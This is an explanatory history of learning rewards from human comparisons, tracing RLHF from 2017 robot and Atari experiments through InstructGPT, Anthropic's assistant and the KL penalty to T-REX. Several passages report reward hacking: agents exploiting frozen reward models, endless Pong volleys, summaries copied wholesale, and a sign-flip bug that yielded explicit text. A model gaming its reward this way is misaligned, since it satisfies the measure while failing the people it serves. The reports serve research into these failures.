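Three other tasks had no reward function to hide from the agent. In the best known, the hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, after about 1,300 comparisons, the car learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

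These tasks come closest to the method's purpose. The backflip shows why comparisons can be easier to provide than demonstrations or a reward formula. Most people can recognise a backflip, but nobody can demonstrate one with a one-legged robot's joints, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. However, the authors gave all the feedback themselves, knew how the system worked, and could judge the results only by watching them.

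### Removing the parts one by one

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. All these tests used simulated answers, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

The most important result came from an experiment that collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. The predictor learned only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes exploited its errors. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same volleys endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player often misses the ball but hardly ever scores, so the early clips gave the predictor little evidence that scoring is good. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

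In earlier work by Finn and colleagues, a robot learned a reward for pouring almonds, and that reward also worked badly for a policy trained from scratch. In both cases, the reward was reliable only for behaviour like that in its training data.

In another test, on only the robot tasks, the judge compared single frames instead of clips. With single frames, the system would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. A longer clip gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge clips of different lengths. Contractors needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which time grew this way.

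They also tried training the network on absolute scores instead of comparisons. The simulated judge reported each clip's exact total reward, and the network learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains more information. Christiano and colleagues thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. For example, most clips might be worth between 0 and 10, but a clip with a fall might be worth −200. A network that is 5 per cent off on the fall has a squared error of 100, as large as if it had predicted 10 for a clip worth 0. Much of the training therefore goes into predicting the exact penalty for falling. With comparisons, the network only has to learn that falling is clearly worse. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was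 consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently. They reported no measurements of this difference, and this test doesn't show it either, because no people took part.

The method for choosing questions, which picked the pairs the system's networks disagreed about, worked less well than random selection on some tasks. Wirth and colleagues had suspected a year earlier that elaborate selection might be unnecessary. Of the last two tests, one replaced the three networks with a single network, and the other removed one of the safeguards against overfitting. Early experiments had favoured both features, but the researchers drew no separate conclusion about either from the final results.

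### Where each part came from

Christiano and colleagues stated unusually clearly which earlier work they drew on. The table lists their main design choices, the work they credited for each, and what they changed.

| Design choice | Credited source | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a reward to people's judgments, improve the policy, ask again | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Neural networks replace a weighted sum of features, and clips replace whole attempts |
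| Ask about pairs of short clips | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | The clips start from different situations, and real people judge them |
| Ask where the reward is most uncertain | Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Disagreement between networks replaces a Gaussian process, and comparisons replace ratings |
| Logistic formula for choices | Bradley and Terry, Luce and Shepard, with Elo as an analogy | The scores are sums of rewards over time |
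| Policy gradients, because the reward keeps changing | Ho and Ermon, 2016 | Human answers change the reward, instead of a discriminator |
| Ties as half a vote each, 10 per cent random answers, normalised rewards | None named | |
| The whole system as a game between a human and a robot | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | The human can only state preferences |

The 2017 paper drew most broadly on the work of Akrour's group. Christiano and colleagues said that the earlier method could rely on hand-coded features because its tasks were simple, with at most four degrees of freedom, while their own robots had dozens. This description is a little unfair, because in the 2012 paper Akrour and colleagues had the robot build its own features. Each feature was a share of time, so the weights were in effect rewards per time step. The 2017 system learned the same kind of quantity with a more flexible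 function.

People needed much less time to compare clips than whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time.

Because Wilson's two clips always started in the same situation, any difference between them came from the agent's choices. Christiano and colleagues couldn't arrange this, because it requires resetting the environment to any chosen state. One clip might therefore show an agent with three lives left and the other an agent about to lose its last. They told contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its situation and to choose the clip "in which better things happen". If a clip began after the agent had died, contractors were to count it as average play. They had to ignore the starting situation because the formula assumes that people judge only the rewards within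 each clip, not the agent's prospects.

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had considered comparisons and rejected them. They accepted that people are better at relative judgments, but objected that a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. They cited a review by the psychologist George Miller, who had estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies in one dimension, such as the pitch of a tone. So they had an expert give numerical ratings to a robot's attempts to grasp an object. A Gaussian process smoothed out the noise in the ratings and estimated the uncertainty of each predicted reward. The expert had to rate an attempt only when this uncertainty was large compared with the usual noise in the ratings.

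Christiano and colleagues adopted the idea of asking for feedback where the model is uncertain, but they used comparisons instead of ratings. By Daniel's estimate, this gave up as much as three quarters of the information in each answer, which may be worthwhile if comparisons are faster and more consistent. Daniel and colleagues had also explained why the reward model and the policy must develop together. An untrained robot performs badly, so a reward model trained only on its early attempts would have no good ones to learn from. The endless Pong volleys were an example of this problem.

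The method of choosing questions also resembles Wilson's query by disagreement, but it may not derive from it, because Christiano and colleagues cite Wilson for the clips and cite Daniel instead for the choice of questions.

Christiano and colleagues also compare rewards to Elo ratings, since a difference in Elo ratings predicts which player will win and a difference in total reward predicts which clip a person will prefer. A difference of 1 in total reward equals about 174 Elo points. They left this comparison and the paragraph on cooperative IRL out of the version published in the conference proceedings. They may have done so only to save space, but the method doesn't depend on either passage.

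"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" describes its main advance over all earlier work as one of scale, making human feedback practical for deep reinforcement learning and teaching much more complex behaviour. This is a fair description, because nearly every part of the method had a precedent. By using the plain logistic formula, the paper also combined the loss that search engines already used with the training loop of preference-based reinforcement learning.

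### What they kept from inverse reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell for IRL, but object that engineers can't apply it directly when people have trouble demonstrating the behaviour, for example with a robot that has many joints and is not shaped like a human. Their method still infers a reward, which they treat as a hidden factor that explains what people do. The only change is that people judge the behaviour instead of demonstrating it.

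They also kept learning the goal separate from learning the behaviour, as Abbeel and Ng had argued for. In another version of the abstract, Christiano and colleagues write that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". They could have got this idea from more than one source. Christiano had worked directly on IRL with Finn, and Akrour's group had described their own method as a variant of inverse optimal control. The most specific influence is on the choice of policy gradients, which they justified with Ho and Ermon's work. They also named guided cost learning as part of a recent trend towards scaling up reward learning, to which their own paper belonged.

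The paper leaves out other parts of IRL. It doesn't cite Ziebart, although its formula is what maximum entropy IRL predicts for a choice between two trajectories, and Christiano had used that model of trajectories a year earlier. It also doesn't repeat the doubts about IRL from Christiano's essays. Christiano had worried in them about simple error models, but the 2017 system used a very simple one, a logistic curve plus a 10 per cent chance of a random answer. This model is easier to defend for a contractor choosing between two short clips than for a person deciding how to live, because the contractor has few opportunities to be tempted or to plan badly.

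Cooperative IRL had even less effect on the design. In cooperative IRL, the human deliberately teaches the robot, but the contractors didn't know how the algorithm worked and weren't trying to teach it beyond giving their answers. Christiano and colleagues considered it a strength that the system worked anyway.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues described the relationship more simply in their 2019 survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They wrote that the goal is to learn a hidden reward "as in IRL, but from human preference instead of a human policy".

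### Sadigh's drivers

A month after the announcements, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues published a method with the same formula and much closer ties to IRL. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) used it to learn how people want a car to drive. Anca Dragan had also co-written the paper on cooperative IRL. The two 2017 papers appeared so close together that neither group is likely to have borrowed from the other.

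Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation, explains the method in full. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which Sadigh says is "as in IRL". There are five features, for the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and the distance to another car. A person sees two short drives that start from the same situation, with the other car moving in the same way in both. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the feature totals of the two drives and w is the list of weights, the probability of choosing A is

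σ( w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ).

Sadigh's formula is the 2017 formula from Christiano and colleagues, with a weighted sum in place of the neural network. Sadigh introduces it as a way to allow for inexact answers and doesn't credit anyone for it.

The learning is Bayesian, as in Ramachandran and Amir's work. At first, all weights up to a certain overall size are equally likely. Each answer makes the weights that disagree with it less likely, which Sadigh calls removing volume. To choose a question, the algorithm calculates how much volume each of the two possible answers would remove on average. It looks for the question where the smaller of these two amounts is largest.

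With the logistic curve, this rule gives two identical drives the highest possible score, although the answer would reveal nothing. The volumes removed by the two answers always add up to 1, so the smaller can be at most one half. Identical drives reach that maximum because each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights are. Sadigh also used a simpler curve to speed up the calculations. It leaves the probability of weights that agree with the answer unchanged and multiplies the probability of the others by e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference in reward that they predict. With this curve, comparing identical drives removes nothing, but if half the plausible weights favour A by 2 and the other half favour B by 2, either answer removes 0.43. Measuring disagreement between networks also gives identical drives a score of zero, because three networks that all predict 50 per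 cent don't disagree.

Sadigh's algorithm generates its questions instead of picking them from a list of recorded clips. It adjusts the starting positions and both drives until the question is as informative as possible. The questions can therefore cover rare situations, such as a choice between two bad outcomes, that ordinary driving data would hardly ever contain. Sadigh proved that, apart from errors of approximation, the algorithm needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 95 per cent as much volume. In simulations with a known reward, it came closer to the true weights than either a version that didn't optimise its questions or one that chose them from a fixed set.

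In a study with real people, each participant answered only ten questions, and the method started from weights that already described reasonable driving. Participants tended to prefer the resulting driving style to versions with altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that people could use the method to teach the car their own preferences. Sadigh attributed this similarity to the limited features and the simulator.

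The two methods differ in how many questions they need. Ten can be enough when someone has already chosen the five features that matter, but a network that starts with only the pixels on a screen needs thousands. In a follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) noted that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions. But designing each question takes so long that people have to wait for it, so they prepared ten at a time. In one version, the program repeatedly finds the two most similar questions in a large set and drops the less informative one until ten are left.

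Sadigh had another reason to avoid demonstrations, which Christiano and colleagues did not mention. Most people can demonstrate driving, but they can only show "how they drive, not how they want the car to drive". Someone who drives aggressively may want a cautious car. In other chapters of the same dissertation, Sadigh did use IRL to learn from recorded driving how human drivers behave, so that an autonomous car could predict what they would do next.

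## 2018 to 2022: what changed when the method moved to language models

Three of the 2017 authors, working with others at DeepMind and OpenAI, brought demonstrations back in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They first trained an agent to imitate an expert player, then improved it with comparisons of clips, using the same logistic formula on summed rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress because they never did anything worth preferring. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to bring an agent to the same level. Most of the comparisons in these experiments were made by a program that used the game's score.

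In one version, the demonstrations also shaped the reward. The program paired clips of the expert with clips of the agent from the start of training, when the agent had only learned to imitate the expert, and automatically labeled the expert's clips as preferred. Tesauro had treated backgammon moves in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues count Ho and Ermon's method as a form of IRL and describe this labeling as closely related to it. The added comparisons helped in games that required exploration but hurt on Breakout, where the demonstrator had played badly.

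They also replaced policy gradients with deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, and had comparable success. Christiano and colleagues had cited Ho and Ermon to justify using policy gradients. This was the most specific thing they took from IRL, but the new results showed that the method didn't require it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave the approach its name and split the problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. The paper is a research agenda, with no experiments or loss function of its own, and it assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Akrour's group had called learning from preferences a variant of IRL, but Leike and colleagues treated IRL as one kind of reward modelling, in which the feedback is behaviour. They objected that behaviour doesn't determine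 the reward and is a slow way to communicate. For example, telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

### From clips to paragraphs

OpenAI moved the method to text in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, a language model trained to continue web text. The researchers trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) concentrated on the Reddit posts and used larger models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to the requests customers typed into OpenAI's system, and called the result InstructGPT.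 A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described a chat assistant built at Anthropic.

| Work | What people judged | Amount of feedback | Formula for choices | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Pairs of clips, plus demonstrations | Up to 6,800 comparisons per game | Logistic, on summed rewards | Beat imitation in 7 of 9 Atari games |
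| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | The best of four texts | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | Luce's rule | People preferred the new style 86 to 88% of the time, but the summaries were mostly copied |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Logistic | People preferred a small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Logistic, averaged over each prompt's pairs | People preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion |
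| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Pairs of chat replies | About 162,000 comparisons | Logistic | Large models became more helpful and less harmful, and did better on nearly all standard tests |

The most instructive failure in this group was a summarisation model that copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted. Improving the formula would not have fixed this, because the reward model had learned the labellers' choices correctly.

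Stiennon and colleagues responded by training the labellers. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work, until the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of pairs. The researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. Bai and colleagues instead let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The method still worked, although the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63 per cent of the time.

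Researchers still used demonstrations, but to train the language model by imitation rather than to infer a reward. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers, and the language model learned to imitate the answers to about 13,000 prompts before any reinforcement learning began. The demonstrations influenced the reward model only indirectly, because it started as a copy of the imitating model with its last layer replaced.

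Meanwhile, the papers stopped discussing IRL. Ibarz and colleagues still had a paragraph on it, and they named Bradley, Terry and Elo. Ziegler and colleagues cite none of the three and no work on IRL. Stiennon and colleagues say their approach to reward modelling came from "learning to rank", the search-engine research that RankNet belonged to. IRL is missing from their account of related work, and from those of Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues. At least one author knew about IRL, since Christiano co-wrote the first three of these language-model papers. They probably left it out because they were writing for people who worked on language, and were comparing their results with other ways of training summarisers and chatbots. This is at least part of the engineering path that Lambert and colleagues blame for IRL's absence.

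### Best of four, and rankings cut into pairs

Reading an article takes much longer than watching a two-second clip. Once a labeller has read it, judging two more summaries costs little extra, so Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time and asked for the best. A choice among four needs Luce's rule. If the labeller picks text b, the loss is

loss = −ln( e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)) ).

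With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first text has a probability of 7.39 / 12.11, or 61 per cent, and choosing it costs 0.49. With only two texts, the formula becomes the usual logistic loss. (The paper prints it without the minus sign, which makes it a quantity to maximise.)

Researchers had first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's texts improved during training. Food researchers had complained of the same inconsistency in the 1950s.

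A choice among four options also conveys more information than a choice between two, at most two bits instead of one. A full ranking of nine answers can convey up to 18.5 bits. Daniel and colleagues had rejected comparisons in 2014 because they carried so little information, and using rankings removes much of that problem.

Stiennon and colleagues went back to having people compare two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank between four and nine answers, then split each ranking into pairs. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so 33,000 rankings would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. For each prompt, they averaged the ordinary logistic loss over all its pairs. Without the averaging, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

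The first approach, shuffling all the pairs into one dataset, made the reward model overfit after a single pass. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a single pass trained the network on the same text eight times, at scattered points, and it could start to memorise particular answers. The solution was to put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step. The network then reads each answer once, computes the nine scores, takes the 36 differences between them and adjusts its weights once. This was much faster, and the model also predicted new comparisons much better.

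The Plackett-Luce model would have handled a ranking without splitting it into pairs. It treats a ranking as a choice of the best item, then the best of the rest. For the earlier items A, B and C, with strengths in the ratio 6 : 1.5 : 1, it gave the ranking A, B, C a probability of 42.4 per cent. Splitting the ranking into three separate contests, A against B, A against C and B against C, gives 0.8 × 0.857 × 0.6, or 41.1 per cent.

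The second number isn't really the probability of a ranking, because three independent contests can also end in a circle, with each answer winning once and losing once. These strengths produce a circle 13.7 per cent of the time, but a person who puts three answers in order can't produce one. The split version treats a ranking of nine answers as 36 independent judgments, whereas Plackett-Luce treats it as eight successive choices.

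With enough data, both losses lead to the same scores if people rank as Plackett-Luce describes, because any two of the answers still come out in the Bradley-Terry proportions. A beats B in 80 per cent of such rankings, whatever C's score is. But the pairs make the evidence look more plentiful than it is, which would mislead anyone who used the number of pairs to work out how certain the scores are.

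Bai and colleagues asked people to choose between two replies at each turn of a conversation and to say how strongly they preferred the one they chose. They discarded the weakest preferences, so they had no ties, and otherwise ignored the strength. They also converted scores to Elo ratings.

The score is a logarithm of odds, but the reinforcement learning algorithm maximises its average as if it measured value. Bradley and Terry meant their scores for ranking, and nothing in their model justifies maximising an average of scores. Suppose one policy always scores 0, while another scores 2 nine times in ten and −15 the tenth time. The second has the higher average, 0.3, although a tenth of its replies are terrible. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, except that earlier work had done so, and they suggest in a footnote that it may be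 better to penalise bad replies more heavily.

### One score for the whole answer

In the 2017 system, the network gave a reward to each of a clip's 25 steps, and the formula compared the two clips' total rewards. From 2019, the reward model read a prompt and a complete text and produced a single number. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model gives no reward at intermediate steps. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. A prompt arrives at random, the language model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends.

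Treating each answer as a whole episode removed most of the problem that IRL was invented to solve. An action can be good because of what it leads to later, so an observer has to separate its immediate reward from future ones, which is why Ng and Russell needed their matrix inequality. When the episode is a single answer, there are no future rewards, so the answer's value is its reward.

Much of the ambiguity goes too. In a sequential task, an expert's behaviour can't show whether the reward includes a shaping bonus. With single answers, and assuming that people choose as the logistic model describes, the only thing left undetermined is a number c(x) that depends on the prompt:

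r(x, y) + c(x).

People compare answers to the same prompt, so c(x), which depends only on the prompt, cancels out of every comparison. It also doesn't affect training, because it raises the score of every answer to that prompt equally. The reward model gives one score per answer, so adding a constant doesn't favor long answers either. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. shift the scores so that the human-written texts average zero.

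The simplification causes a problem in conversation. When a user asks a vague question, a confident guess may look more helpful than a request for clarification, even if the request would lead to a better conversation. A careful labeller can allow for this, but the score then depends partly on the labeller's forecast of how the conversation would go. Knox and Stone had relied on the same kind of forecast in TAMER.

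Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained a chatbot on signs of how people had reacted to it, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation. Their algorithm took the person's reply into account when it estimated the value of the last word of the chatbot's message. They thought that asking people to press a button for feedback would not scale, but explicit feedback became the more common approach, at least for the next few years.

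Training the reward model is no longer a sequential problem, but training the policy still is, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the training algorithm has to divide credit for the final score among the tokens. For this, all four language-model papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

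### Fewer clever questions, and feedback in batches

To make the most of scarce human answers, the 2017 design used disagreement among three networks to choose which questions to ask. This method had already done worse than random selection on some tasks in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random selection and slowed down the updates, so they dropped it. The language-model papers train a single reward model for each policy, though Ziegler and colleagues listed ways of choosing informative questions as something to try in future.

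The other was continuous feedback. Christiano and colleagues had warned that a reward model trained only on early behaviour would mislead the policy later, and Ibarz and colleagues found more evidence of this. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. In the games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, and their predicted reward climbed while their true score collapsed. Lasting exploitation appeared only when the feedback had stopped. Leike and colleagues therefore proposed training the reward model and the agent together, with the user in the loop.

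In the first results on text, Ziegler and colleagues found no difference on the two style tasks between collecting all the choices at the start and collecting them throughout training, but for summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with continuous feedback about 65 per cent of the time. The style tasks may have been easier because they needed so little data. It probably also helped that GPT-2 could already write, so four of its continuations would often include an example of what people wanted, unlike early clips of Pong.

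Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended giving up continuous feedback. Labelling, reward training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any one of them stopped everything. The reward model might also learn from a careless worker's answers before the labelling company identified that worker. They proposed that researchers instead collect a batch of choices, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy against it, and then collect the next batch of choices between the new policy's outputs.

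Stiennon and colleagues adopted this over several rounds and called it the offline setting. InstructGPT came closer to what the 2017 paper had warned against, since most of its comparisons involved answers from models that had only learned to imitate demonstrations. Bai and colleagues moved back towards continuous feedback by retraining the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks and giving the new policies to the crowdworkers.

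They also ran a controlled test of whether comparing replies from updated models helps. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models, and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and weekly updated models, with all other settings identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The 2017 warning therefore still applied to chatbots, but weekly updates were enough to get much of the benefit.

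### The KL penalty

Continuous feedback keeps the reward model accurate as the policy moves into new territory. The alternative is to stop the policy from moving so far. Ziegler and colleagues did this by training on a modified reward,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the original language model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the original to write some text, that text loses 2.3β points.

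Without the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily!" The reward model had not been trained on such text and gave it high scores. In the style tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

One night a programming mistake flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed fluent while aiming for the lowest human ratings. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model was writing only sexually explicit text by the time the researchers woke up.

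The idea came from work on generating music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues started with a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody, but whose tunes tended to wander. They rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Because they doubted that the rules captured everything that makes a tune good, they also penalised it for diverging from a fixed copy of the original network. They did the same with a network that designed drug-like molecules. In the 2019 chatbot, the penalty served a purpose closer to the one it serves in RLHF. The chatbot had to learn from a fixed collection of past conversations, so the researchers wanted its output to stay close to the kind of text in that collection. Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers.

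*Sequence Tutor* drew on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior behaviour. In earlier methods, the prior was usually the policy from the previous step, as in guided cost learning, or a uniform distribution. Jaques and colleagues instead used a trained model as the prior and kept it fixed.

The penalty determines the form of the best policy. For a single prompt, the problem is to maximise

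Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ), subject to Σ π(y) = 1.

With a multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − β + λ = 0,

and therefore

π(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the original model's probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the reward. Direct preference optimization later started from this equation.

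Suppose the original model gives three sensible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The original model also gives a string of gibberish a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10. With β = 1, the policy gives the sensible answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, and writes the gibberish about once in 90,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, it writes almost only gibberish.

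This exponential resembles the one in maximum entropy IRL. Jaques and colleagues point out in their 2019 chatbot paper that the penalty has two parts. The term β ln ρ(y) favours text that is likely under the original model, and −β ln π(y) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying varied. If the original model gave every answer the same probability, the first term would be the same for every answer. Only the reward and the entropy bonus would then affect the solution, which would be Ziebart's formula with the scores divided by β. *Sequence Tutor* mentions this link, describing maximum entropy IRL as KL control with a flat prior.

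The two fields use the formula for different purposes, though. Ziebart and colleagues used it to describe taxi drivers and inferred the reward from their routes. In RLHF, it describes the policy that engineers are trying to produce from a reward they already have. RLHF researchers credit control theory for the formula, and the link with IRL that Jaques and colleagues noticed is mathematical.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence, so the best policy is the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two distances. The penalty measures how far the policy is from the original model, while training as a whole reduces the policy's distance from the posterior.

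Real training does not necessarily reach that posterior. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each level of divergence and found that their trained policy fell significantly short of it after the usual two million samples, though longer training mostly closed the gap. Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, while a reply needs a lead of a whole point to win 73 per cent of comparisons. They thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". With a β that small, the ideal policy would put nearly all its probability on the few highest-scoring replies, so training must have stopped well short of that policy.

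How far the policy has moved from its starting point seems to matter more than how engineers limit that movement. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the predicted reward at a given divergence but not the true reward.

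## 2019 to 2026: inverse reinforcement learning returns to preference learning

While chatbot developers stopped discussing IRL, other researchers were openly combining it with preference learning. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addresses a weakness of IRL. IRL usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem close to optimal, so a learner given poor demonstrations ends up performing about as poorly. The paper's method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which may all be poor, and fits a neural network that gives the better ones a higher total reward.

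### Ranked demonstrations

T-REX uses the 2017 system's logistic loss on summed rewards, and Brown and colleagues say they build on that work. They credit the formula to Luce and Shepard, and to Bradley and Terry, whom the first IRL papers on noisy experts did not credit.

A ranking also rules out the zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell. The zero reward gives either order of a pair a probability of one half, which is a loss of 0.69 per pair, and any reward that orders the pairs correctly has a lower loss.

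For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 full games by an agent at successive stages of its training and ranked these demonstrations by their true scores. The policy that T-REX trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, where it scored zero, and more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, it averaged 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. Ho and Ermon's imitation method did not match the best demonstration in any of the eight games. T-REX's largest gain was in Q\*bert, where it scored 32,346 against 800, but the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game, and the agent had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge.

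On Pong, the reward T-REX learned favored long games with no clear winner. The endless volleys of 2017 were similar, and both results came from collecting all the preference data at the start.

Those rankings came from the game's own score, which a real user wouldn't have. When online workers compared the recordings instead, they agreed with the true order on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For simulated robots, the researchers also tried ranking the recordings by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

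Brown and colleagues call T-REX an IRL algorithm, while Sun and van der Schaar list it with RLHF under preference-based reinforcement learning. Both labels are reasonable, because T-REX learns from demonstrations but its loss uses only their ranking.

### Pushes, instructions and off switches

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, went further and treated nearly everything a person does around a robot as a choice. If the person picks option c from a set of options, the probability is

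P(c) = e^(β r(c)) / (sum of e^(β r(c′)) over all options c′ in the set).

Here r(c) is the return of the robot behaviour that the option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks good options. Kinds of feedback differ only in the set of options and the behaviours those options stand for.

| What the person does | Options in the set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | Itself |
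| Demonstrates the task | Every possible trajectory | Itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or finishing the plan |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | The average over all behaviour that obeys it |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

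With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and with every trajectory in the set it is the formula of maximum entropy IRL. The scheme also lets a robot learn from a person pressing the off switch as it would from a comparison, although nobody showed the person two clips. If finishing the plan would be worth 3 less than stopping, and β is 1, the person presses the switch with probability σ(3), or 95 per cent.

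The weak point is the set of options, which the robot usually has to guess. If a driver takes the slow road because they have never heard of the motorway, a robot that includes the motorway in the set will infer that the driver prefers slow roads. A comparison avoids this by showing the person all the options. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but point out that nobody could list every trajectory for a person to choose from, whereas a demonstrator searches through them on their own.

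Because each kind of feedback has a probability, a robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The researchers had a program choose which kind to ask for next, based on an estimate of how much the robot would learn from each. In their environments, demonstrations were best at the beginning, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Ibarz and colleagues had already chosen the same order by hand.

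Jeon and colleagues unified these methods after they had been developed, and had to alter some of them slightly to make them fit. Their paper therefore shows that the methods share a form, but not that one came from another. It is better evidence that the people involved were talking to each other by 2020. Anca Dragan had co-written both the cooperative IRL paper and Sadigh's paper on comparisons. Jeon and colleagues also thank Christiano for comments on the manuscript and Hadfield-Menell for his views on how demonstrations relate to comparisons.

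### What each kind of evidence can settle

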